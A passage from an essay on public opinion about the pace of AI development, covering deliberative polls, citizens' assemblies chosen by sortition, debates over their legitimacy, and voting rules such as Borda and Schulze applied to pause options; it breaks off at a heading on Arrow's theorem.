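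Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed and that practitioners need to engage more with people outside the industry. Their results give little support to the first recommendation. About 30% of their public respondents worked in other parts of the technology industry, and these respondents' views did not differ significantly from everyone else's. But there were only about 60 people in this group, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

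Defenders of public opinion can also say that a person doesn't need technical knowledge to judge a risk unacceptable. Someone who can't explain how a reactor works can still refuse to live beside one with a one in a hundred chance of melting down. Engineers know more about the chance of a meltdown, but not about how much danger other people should accept. But the person still needs to know the chance. Almost everyone would accept one in a billion, so someone who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth has only a provisional reason to refuse. Experts themselves disagree about the figure for advanced AI, so deferring to them wouldn't settle the matter.

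Experts also have a personal stake in AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners' pay and careers may benefit from faster development. These interests don't make practitioners' forecasts wrong, and people who expect good things from AI may be more likely to choose the field. But they make practitioners who see AI's effects as negative more persuasive, since those practitioners have less to gain from saying so.

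### A wish for caution or support for a policy

Doubts about non-attitudes weaken the finding that Americans want caution less than they weaken other findings. To answer a question about safety and speed, people need a sense of what they might lose and how much they care about it, and most adults have that. Biały and colleagues distinguish an attitude (a favourable or unfavourable leaning) from an opinion (a more explicit judgement). The majorities favouring safety are good evidence of an attitude, even if many of those people couldn't defend it at length.

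To hold a settled view on a specific policy, people need some idea of what it would do, what it would cost and what the government could do instead. Few are likely to have considered all of that before a pollster asks, which may be one reason support for a pause varies so much between polls. Questions about who should license AI systems, how a law should define superintelligence or how to check that China is keeping an agreement probably produce even more answers that don't reflect a settled view.

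People's answers also depend on how close a question is to their everyday lives. Whether to build a data centre nearby is a specific policy question, but people can picture the building and its neighbours. Converse's results suggest that they would answer it more steadily than a question about an international treaty. A senator can therefore cite the polls as evidence that Americans want AI companies to be careful, but has much weaker grounds for saying that Americans have made up their minds about a particular bill.

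## Deliberative polls: what people think after briefing and discussion

Few people have worked out the benefits and drawbacks of a pause on advanced AI, but a pollster can brief them, let them discuss it and then ask them again. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed this method, called deliberative polling, in the late 1980s. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Deliberative polls on AI have so far dealt with chatbots, AI agents and the algorithms that public bodies and businesses use to make decisions about people, but none seems to have addressed how fast companies should develop AI.

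### From the first survey to the second

Organisers start by surveying a random sample of the population. For America in One Room, a 2019 event on immigration, healthcare and three other policy areas, NORC picked addresses at random and recruited 526 registered voters, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026).

Participants then receive a briefing, checked for balance by outsiders, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, which can be a program if the event is online. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's platform, which controls the speaking queue on a video call, prompts people who haven't volunteered to talk and intervenes if someone is uncivil. A typical agenda has three to six items, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Participants then draft, edit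 and rank questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in a session for all the groups.

Finally, everyone takes the survey again. Each person answers separately, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Unlike a citizens' assembly, the groups don't have to agree or write recommendations.

Many events also have a control group, whose members take both surveys but get no briefing and no discussion. Researchers can then estimate the effect of deliberating:

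effect = change among participants − change in the control group

Suppose support for a pause falls from 60% to 50% among participants, and from 60% to 56% in the control group because of good news about AI that month. Deliberation then accounts for six of the ten points that participants' support fell. One of the three events in *Beyond Polarization* had no control group, so the researchers couldn't make this comparison for it.

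### What the public would think

An ordinary poll estimates what people think now, while a deliberative poll estimates what the population would think if everyone had gone through the same briefing and discussion. The two figures can differ without either being wrong. If only 50% of a deliberating sample said at the end of a weekend that AI was developing too quickly, AP-NORC's 64% would still be the right figure for current American opinion, and a senator who said only half the country thought so would be misreporting it.

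Fishkin defends the counterfactual figure on the grounds that considered judgements are a better guide to policy than answers people give without thinking. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) add that people with opposing politics can accept the process as fair without agreeing on where it should lead, because participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. In data from four American events, they found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The change is small, but it is evidence against the fear that political discussion only hardens people's views.

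A deliberative poll shows what people would think after one particular briefing. A longer briefing, other experts or another month's news might lead them to different conclusions, so anyone who cites the result as "the informed view" has to be ready to defend that briefing. The rest of the country also hasn't deliberated. A government that followed 500 well-briefed people against the wishes of millions of others would have to persuade those others or override them, though the poll would give it some evidence that persuasion could work.

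### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

The fullest published figures come from a forum that Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI chatbots, held with Stanford in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users, on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell people it is a bot and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship. Participants in each country deliberated separately, and another 1,108 people formed the control groups. The table shows the shares of participants who thought AI had a positive impact and who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

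| Country | Positive impact, before | Positive impact, after | Had used a chatbot, before | Had used a chatbot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

These figures show changes among participants, without subtracting changes in the control groups. Views of AI improved in all four countries, but participants also became more aware of its faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. In Germany, agreement rose most for a statement about privacy and data security. Participants became less worried that students would lose the ability to think critically, by seven points in Brazil but by less than one in the United States.

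Some of the optimism may have come from trying chatbots such as ChatGPT. The share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the deliberations, and regular users of AI expect less harm from it than non-users do. But trying a chatbot tells people little about whether companies can control much stronger systems.

The forum didn't measure support for regulation. Someone can want chatbots to identify themselves without wanting a government to require it.

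Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and around 1,000 more were in the control groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports large increases in several countries in how beneficial participants thought AI was. Participants also became less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI, a claim that had gained support in 2023.

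Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* gives figures for what seems to be the Indian part of that forum. Support for letting users select and update what an AI system remembers about them rose by 17.9%, more than for any other proposal. Participants also became more favourable to AI that nudges users unprompted, but less favourable to agents that act on their own without being transparent about it. They were willing to let AI take more initiative but also wanted more control over it, so enthusiasm for AI can rise without support for rules falling.

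In November 2025, Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined an industry-wide forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's culture to agents that guess it from location or language. These findings describe participants' views after the discussions, but Meta's summary gives no before-and-after percentages to show how much those views changed.

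### Public services and Colorado's AI law

Deliberation has also raised support for AI in government. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, describe an event with a control group that covered three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and handling parole. Once participants knew more about these uses, their overall support for them rose. The researchers treat this as experimental evidence that knowledge increases support. But participants received both the briefing and the discussions, so comparing them with the control group can't show how much of the change came from knowledge alone.

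In October 2025, Stanford's lab held the AI event that dealt most directly with regulation. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI. It required businesses to notify consumers before using a high-risk system to make a "consequential decision" about them, and to explain the decision afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use these systems. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

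The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this design but leaves the results to a separate report, so it doesn't show whether support for the law rose or fell. The size of the groups also limits what the results can show. If they were simple random samples, the margin of error for comparing participants with controls after the event would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Tracking how each person's views changed can narrow those margins, but chance could still explain a fairly large difference in Colorado, the state whose law was under discussion.

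The nearest evidence on support for regulation itself comes from a related method in which people weigh arguments but don't meet. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the University of Maryland survey that also covered autonomous weapons. Respondents were receptive to the main objection, that regulation may harm innovation, but after hearing it, majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI.

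### The question nobody has put to a deliberating sample

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists its work on technology in *Understanding AI Adoption* and *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. Besides the industry forum and Meta's series, the lists include events on information integrity in Taiwan, AI in schools and internet governance. In *AI Wearables*, the lab and Meta also asked 550 people in the United States and India about these devices, mainly in connection with privacy. None of the listed events is about the pace of development, a pause or superintelligence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deliberative Polling*, proposed using the method to study opinion on artificial general intelligence, and Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a citizens' assembly on pace.

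Claims about what an informed public would want on the pace of AI development are therefore guesses. Neither supporters nor opponents of a pause can cite a deliberative poll that shows whether Americans would back one once they understood the risks and benefits.

Opponents have some indirect evidence. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum became more positive about AI in every country, and Arnesen, Tai and Serban say in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research has shown deliberative polling can have this effect. But a briefing on advanced AI would have to cover loss of control as well as everyday usefulness. It could also mention that some heads of AI companies want to slow down. Landemore and Tang report that Dario Amodei called for easing the pace on 12 September 2026, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours. I would not expect a result about chatbots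 to predict how people respond to such a briefing.

A stop-or-continue question can work in a deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea held one on whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives the results for people who took a side: 57.0% favoured resuming before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The balance hardly changed, but by the end participants had heard the arguments against their view. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about Meta's forum, counting opinions that stayed the same as considered judgements too. If 64% of a sample still said AI was developing too fast after hearing the best case for speed, the figure would be better evidence of considered opinion than it is now.

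A deliberative poll on AI would need more than two options, because support for a pause falls steeply when people can choose safety rules instead. It would also need real people rather than AI agents. In the Korean study, simulated panels of AI agents built from actual survey respondents' records ended with 44% to 53% in favour of resuming, well below the real panel's 59%.

### Briefings, sponsors and dropouts

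Whoever writes the briefing could steer the result. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin answers that participants weigh the pros and cons of each proposal and put their own questions to "panels of competing experts". Outsiders also check the materials. For the 2025 forum on agents, these reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions, according to the Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels, and *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* had announced the Collective Intelligence Project's partnership with the forum. These checks should catch a slanted sentence or a missing counterargument, but they are less likely to catch an assumption that the organisers, reviewers and experts all share.

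An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues gives some independent support to the briefings. In it, 4,088 Americans talked to AI chatbots about proposals from four deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. Opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same directions as in the original events, but only among people who had discussed those subjects. This makes it less likely that quirks of Stanford's materials or group pressure caused the original shifts. The support is weakest on AI policy because AI companies built all six chatbots, including one from Meta.

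A different problem is that a sponsoring company's interests can shape a forum. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users, and one of the 2025 forum's guiding questions was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" That question assumes the company will build the agents, though the company may well need to know the answer. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine similar work commissioned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta.

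Fishkin defends the industry forum as a way to involve the public in shaping how agents behave and to keep the technology in line with society's values. In his favour, participants have reached conclusions inconvenient for the sponsors, such as the Indian sample's growing opposition to agents that act without transparency. But a sponsor that chooses the subject can shape the outcome without influencing any answers. Companies competing to build stronger AI have little reason to pay for a weekend of deliberation on whether they should stop, which may be part of why nobody has held one.

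Dropouts make it harder to generalise from the sample to the public. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Of those it invited, 39% finished, compared with 74% of the control group. If it had invited everyone who was interested, about 13% of the people interviewed would have finished. Chang and colleagues still say that the weighted results generalise to each country's population.

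Organisers using Fishkin's method can partly check for self-selection by comparing the views that participants and controls held at the start. If they match, those who took part were not unusually keen on AI or hostile to it. But everyone in both groups had expressed interest in a series of online discussions, so the comparison can't show how the uninterested two thirds would have responded. A random sample of addresses, like the one used for America in One Room, is a better starting point, although some people will always decline to attend a weekend event.

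Participants also can't add their own proposals to the survey, though they can ask the experts about anything. Organisers keep the wording fixed so that they can compare answers from before and after the discussion. But a group that concluded that nobody should build AI agents would have had no obvious way to record that in a survey about how agents should behave.

The result of a deliberative poll is not binding. Colorado's legislature later passed a bill in 2026 that removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Meta says its forum on virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a speech-detection tool, to people who create virtual worlds. This effect was real but modest, and Meta was free to refuse it. Landemore, in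 *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, credits Meta with proving that public deliberation can work at a large scale, but wants a standing global institution in place of "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

Governments can choose to give a deliberative poll more force. The method contributed to constitutional changes in Mongolia, and South Korea's government promised to respect the outcome of the reactor poll and did so by resuming construction.

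## Citizens' assemblies: who is chosen and what they can decide

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, a method called sortition. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the members write recommendations together and vote on them, so they can propose a policy that no pollster thought to ask about. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide and describes them as slow, costly and hard to scale up.

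The best-known success of a citizens' assembly was in Ireland. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts that Irish politicians had long avoided addressing the constitutional ban on abortion for fear of alienating voters. In 2017 an assembly recommended liberalising the law, and voters repealed the ban in a referendum the following year.

### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

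Organisers usually begin by writing to thousands of people at random. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical response rate at between 2% and 5%. The organisers then choose the members by lottery from those who accept. Because volunteers differ from the population, the lottery uses quotas that set the minimum and maximum number of members with a given trait. An assembly of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Other quotas usually cover age, region and education.

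Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people in a region where half of adults have a degree. A fifth of graduates and a fifth of non-graduates follow AI news closely. Both graduates and people who follow AI news closely are more willing to take part.

| Group | Invited | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who follow AI | 1,000 | 120 |
| Other graduates | 4,000 | 120 |
| Non-graduates who follow AI | 1,000 | 80 |
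| Other non-graduates | 4,000 | 80 |

Graduates make up 60% of the 400 volunteers. A quota of 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates brings their share back down to half in the assembly. But half the volunteers in each education group follow AI closely, so about 20 of the 40 members will too, compared with eight in an assembly that matched the region.

A quota for interest in AI would fix this. The organisers of the UK's 2020 climate assembly set a similar quota for concern about climate change. But organisers can only set quotas for traits they have thought of and can measure in the population, so volunteers may still differ from everyone else in other ways, such as their trust in institutions or how many weekends they have free.

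*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes how members were chosen for an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey, 177 volunteered for four days of meetings and 40 served. People with a university education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 38% of members, so the lottery among volunteers brought their share below what it had been among respondents. The lottery did less to correct the under-representation of people on the political right, who made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and three of the 37 members who stated a position.

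The 734 respondents probably weren't representative of the region either. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI from responding, and the lottery had no target for familiarity.

Campaigners may also be more likely than other people to accept an invitation to serve. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered an online group where readers interested in a planned world assembly could coordinate on AI safety. Supporters of faster development could organise in the same way. Random invitations limit the effect, since nobody can volunteer without receiving one.

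### A fairer lottery among volunteers

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. In the invented example, a graduate has a 20 in 240 chance (8.3%) and a non-graduate has a 20 in 160 chance (12.5%). No lottery could fill the quotas and give both the same chance. But with six or seven sets of quotas, a poor procedure can make the chances far more unequal than they need to be.

Flanigan and colleagues found this problem in a procedure that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had been using. It picked members one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. It usually produced a valid assembly, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. The researchers scored how over-represented each volunteer's traits were by dividing each trait's share of the pool by its share of the places, then multiplying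 the results. A graduate in the example scores 60/50, or 1.2. If people over 60 made up 40% of the pool and had 25% of the places, a graduate over 60 would score 1.2 × 1.6, or 1.92. The volunteers with the highest scores, who had several over-represented traits, consistently had some of the lowest chances of being chosen.

The researchers' own algorithm, Leximin, sets the probability of each possible panel before it chooses one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo volunteer for a panel of two that must include one graduate and one non-graduate. Ana and Ben have degrees and Cleo doesn't, so the only possible panels are Ana with Cleo and Ben with Cleo. If the first panel has probability *p*, Ana's chance of being chosen is *p*, Ben's is 1 − *p* and Cleo's is 1. Leximin makes the lowest of these chances as high as possible, so it sets *p* to one half and gives the two panels equal odds.

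A real pool allows far too many possible panels to list. The algorithm starts with a few that satisfy the quotas and sets the odds of drawing each one so that the lowest chance any person has of being selected is as high as possible. It then looks for another panel that would improve the result, and repeats this until there is none. After that, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, then the third-lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the final odds.

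Flanigan and colleagues tested both procedures on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. Under the older procedure, at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less, while under Leximin nobody's chance was below 2.6%. In the median assembly, the older procedure gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than anyone had under Leximin. Organisers can also make the draw visible. For an assembly in Michigan, they numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999 and picked one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could check how many of the panels they were on.

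Leximin doesn't limit how high a person's chance of being selected can be, which gives some people a reason to lie. In the example, a graduate who claimed not to have a degree would raise their chance from 8.3% to 12.4%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) considers a rule that minimizes the highest chance, but finds that it often leaves many volunteers with no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing the panel as randomly as the quotas allow, so that the quotas alone determine the odds. All of these methods choose only from the small minority of people who volunteered.

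### What assemblies on AI have recommended

The EPFL AI Center, at the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with a foundation. No public authority commissioned it. Over two weekends in November 2025, the members heard experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals. The preamble to their proposals describes AI as developing "very rapidly, perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

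The members responded to that complaint by asking politicians to speed up. Their proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, a task force on cybercrime and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the proposals would pause or slow AI development, and one is for secure funding for AI research and development. The preamble does include a call to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but the organisers compiled it from members' remarks, whereas the members approved the exact wording of the proposals.

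The Swiss result is still weak evidence against a pause. Members could choose their own issues and so could have proposed one, but the main introductory talk covered AI's history, workings and resources, open models, and Swiss projects. Nothing in the published programme indicates that anyone argued for or against a pause. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

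EPFL, the host, may also have influenced the agenda. The proposal on research funding names it as a possible recipient, and the scientist who gave the introductory talk works at its AI Center. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few probably felt steered, though people don't always notice when the choice of speakers narrows a discussion. The EPFL AI Center presents the proposals as a basis for later debate and doesn't mention any authority committing to act on them.

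The stakeholder assembly held in Edinburgh in March 2026 did not use a lottery to make its participants a cross-section of the public. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes how 99 people from government, health services, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public spent one day at 13 discussion tables. Each table wrote policy actions on cards, and facilitators grouped similar ones on a wall. Several tables called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Others wanted fines or bans for online platforms that break child safety law. Participants repeatedly raised concerns about who should control AI and benefit from it, but did not dispute whether to develop it.

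The University of Edinburgh wrote the recommendations and proposed itself as the permanent assembly's institutional partner, so it would gain if the UK government adopted the proposal. But there is some evidence of wider demand for more public influence. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60% of UK adults said they lacked meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

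Public authorities have mostly asked assemblies how the authorities themselves should use technology. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents selected by lottery spent three weekends on how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, and that a public discussion with county officials was planned for November 2026. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes plans for about 65 Brussels residents to meet in autumn 2026 and advise the regional government on sustainable digital technology. A local government can act on such advice without anyone else's agreement, but it can't control how fast companies elsewhere develop advanced AI.

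In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI, whose members came from across England, deliberated for a week while governments met at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Its first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). But the panel had no formal role at the summit, and its members followed the talks through updates and attended fringe events.

### Plans for a global assembly

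In 2024, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, and the ISWE Foundation published a report with five options for global deliberation. Organisers could convene an independent assembly of people from around the world, or have citizens review the international AI summits and the scientific reports prepared for them. They could also run separate dialogues in many countries, collect views through an online platform, or add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

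These options differ in how much influence and independence they offer. An independent assembly could choose its own questions, including whether to pause AI development, but no government would be waiting for its answers. A review tied to a summit would have an audience of ministers, who might expect to set the questions. Separate dialogues could reach more people, but somebody would have to reconcile their conclusions.

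Since then the campaign has focused on gaining access to international meetings. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop held with the Swiss foreign ministry's democracy section to prepare for the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organisers of that dialogue, and of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, to create "docking points" where officials would consider the results of deliberations from around the world. After the July dialogue, the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next one. By September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies, and the global assembly was still a proposal.

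Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposes a more ambitious three-stage plan. AI chatbots would first consult hundreds of millions of users and draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Fewer people would then discuss and revise the statement online, with AI facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could amend or replace the statement.

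Landemore proposes starting with chatbots because she thinks there may be no time to begin with assemblies. She concedes that their users may not represent humanity and that the models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. The companies that own the chatbots would also run the first consultation on how they should be governed, which is a serious weakness even if later stages correct the draft. The final text would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and political pressure. In the later article, Landemore calls for an assembly on the pace of AI development that would be independent of both governments and AI companies.

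### Which tasks suit an assembly

A global assembly on the pace of AI development would need to know which part of the decision it was responsible for. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes four tasks. Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, work that requires judgements about purposes and benefits from a slow process. Xiyue's example is the French climate convention, which worked out policies to meet an emissions target while considering who should bear the costs.

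Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. If an AI system gets into other companies' computers, investigators need specialist knowledge and have to work quickly, and sharing the details with an assembly could help someone repeat the attack. These reasons are strongest in the first days. An assembly might still contribute to an inquiry months later, since courts regularly ask randomly selected jurors to decide what happened after hearing experts disagree.

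Officials also need to choose an emergency response quickly, but they may abuse their powers if they act without limits. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits in advance. The assembly might, for example, let a regulator shut down a data centre for three days without a court order, but not for a month. Officials could then act at once within rules that citizens had considered calmly.

Finally, Xiyue would have an assembly review whether institutions acted legitimately. After a shutdown, members could judge whether officials had kept to the limits and treated the company fairly. This would be hard to do well if the important evidence were secret, and members would have to avoid blaming officials for risks that became obvious only later.

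A pause doesn't fit into any one of these tasks, because it combines a judgement about acceptable risk with forecasts about technology and about what China would do. An assembly could say it would accept a two-year pause to halve the chance of a catastrophe. Experts would still have to estimate whether the pause would achieve that, and if they disagreed, someone would have to decide which of them to believe. Supporters of an assembly on the pace of AI development can reply that elected politicians face the same problem, usually with less time to study it.

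### Blind deference and rule by lot

Even if an assembly makes an excellent decision, people who took no part in it need a reason to accept it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that giving assemblies the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to them blindly, obeying conclusions whose reasons they have never weighed. In her view, citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws as justified and can contest them when they don't.

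Defenders of assemblies answer that the members resemble the population, so people can trust them to decide as the public would. Lafont responds that members stop resembling the population once they have learned and changed their minds, which is the purpose of deliberating. Suppose most of the public favours a pause and an assembly votes 24 to 16 against it. A supporter of the pause knows that some people like her changed their minds, but not whether she would have done the same, so the vote alone gives her no reason to change her view.

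Voters also defer to legislators, and few read the laws that parliaments pass, but they can compare the positions candidates campaign on and vote legislators out. Members of an assembly don't face election, and their role ends when the assembly does. Lafont therefore wants assemblies to inform and challenge public debate but leave the decision to the wider public. An assembly could, for example, draw attention to a neglected danger or show that a majority view doesn't survive scrutiny.

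Landemore defends giving assemblies real power in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections keep most citizens out of office because they favour people with ambition, money and connections. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern, and regular rotation stops members from becoming a separate political class. She also argues that a group with varied experience is better at solving problems than a group of similar people, even if the similar people are individually more able. Assemblies have a further advantage in AI policy, because their members don't seek re-election and so don't need campaign money from AI companies.

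The equality in this argument is partly theoretical. Only people who volunteer can be selected, and in a global assembly of 1,000, even an equal chance for everyone would be about one in eight million. A single vote among millions also has little influence, but every voter can cast one. Freedom from re-election also means the public can't punish members who ignore it or take a bribe. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that most assemblies have contributed to policymaking, although some theorists want them to replace legislatures.

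Ireland's arrangement meets much of Lafont's objection without giving up what Landemore values. The assembly did the slow work and published its reasons, and every voter could then accept or reject the change. Landemore's own plan for AI includes referendums for similar reasons. A country could decide on a pause this way if its constitution allowed it, but the United States has no provision for a national referendum, so Congress would still have to decide.

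## Combining many people's answers into one view

When voters choose between two options, as the Irish did on abortion, the larger side wins and few people dispute the method. With three or more options, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning individual views into a collective result. Two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same views, though on some questions about AI almost any rule gives the same answer.

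### Options along one line

In Quinnipiac University's four-option question about AI companies, 47% of adults chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping, so neither group is a majority. Suppose the other 23% all want development to continue at its present pace or faster. If respondents lined up from stopping to slowing to continuing, the person in the middle, whom theorists call the median voter, would want to slow down.

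Slowing would also win a separate vote against each alternative if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be ordered so that each person has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. People who want to continue would then prefer slowing to stopping, so slowing would beat stopping by 70% to 30%. People who want to stop would prefer slowing to continuing, so slowing would beat continuing by 77% to 23%. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite always wins such votes when preferences are single-peaked. Theorists call an option that beats every other one head to head a Condorcet winner.

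Some people's preferences have two peaks. For example, someone could want a complete stop but prefer continuing at full speed to slowing down, because they think a slowdown would give China the lead without making anyone safer. But continuing could beat slowing only if more than nine in ten of the people who want to stop had this preference.

Slowing also wins on first choices alone, but that result depends more on how the poll divides the options. Suppose Quinnipiac had offered two kinds of slowdown, one through safety rules and one through limits on data centres, and supporters of slowing had split evenly between them. Without anyone changing their mind, each option would have got 23.5%, and stopping would have come first with 30%.

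A poll could also ask for a number, such as how many months a pause should last. If three people answer 0, 6 and 60, the average is 22 months and the median is 6. The person who answered 60 can raise the average to 202 by answering 600 instead, but the median stays at 6.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

If people care about who else pauses as well as whether to pause, the options can no longer be ordered along a single line. Suppose they rank three policies for a country: pausing alone, pausing only under a treaty with its rivals, and continuing development.

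| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Pause alone | Treaty | Continue |
| 33% | Treaty | Continue | Pause alone |
| 32% | Continue | Pause alone | Treaty |

Each of these rankings makes sense. The 35% think the danger is too urgent to wait for other countries. The 33% think a pause works only if rivals join, and that pausing alone would let rivals pull ahead. The 32% don't want a pause, but they would rather have one their own government can end at will than one fixed by a treaty.

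Pausing alone beats the treaty by 67% to 33%, the treaty beats continuing by 68% to 32%, and continuing beats pausing alone by 65% to 35%. The majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever policy the government chooses, about two thirds of people would prefer a specific one of the other two. Preferences can't be single-peaked under any ordering of the policies, because then the middle policy would be nobody's last choice, and each policy is the last choice of about a third of people.

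The table shows the winner under six rules. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The Schulze method compares chains of head-to-head victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. It ranks pausing alone above continuing because the narrowest victory in the chain from pausing alone to continuing is 67%, while continuing beats pausing alone directly with only 65%.

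| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Pause alone, with 35% |
| Drop the option with fewest first choices, then hold a runoff | Pause alone, by 67% to 33% |
| Borda count, points per 100 people | Pause alone, with 102 to the treaty's 101 and 97 for continuing |
| Schulze method | Pause alone |
| Most approvals, if everyone approves of their top two | Treaty, with 68% |
| Choose the kind of pause, then vote on whether to have it | Continue, by 65% to 35% |

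The last rule resembles the procedure in legislatures, where members usually settle a bill's content before they vote on whether to pass it. Here that procedure leaves the country with no pause, even though 68% would prefer a treaty to continuing. A chair able to change the order of the votes could make any of the three policies win, because the policy that enters last always wins.

### Arrow's theorem

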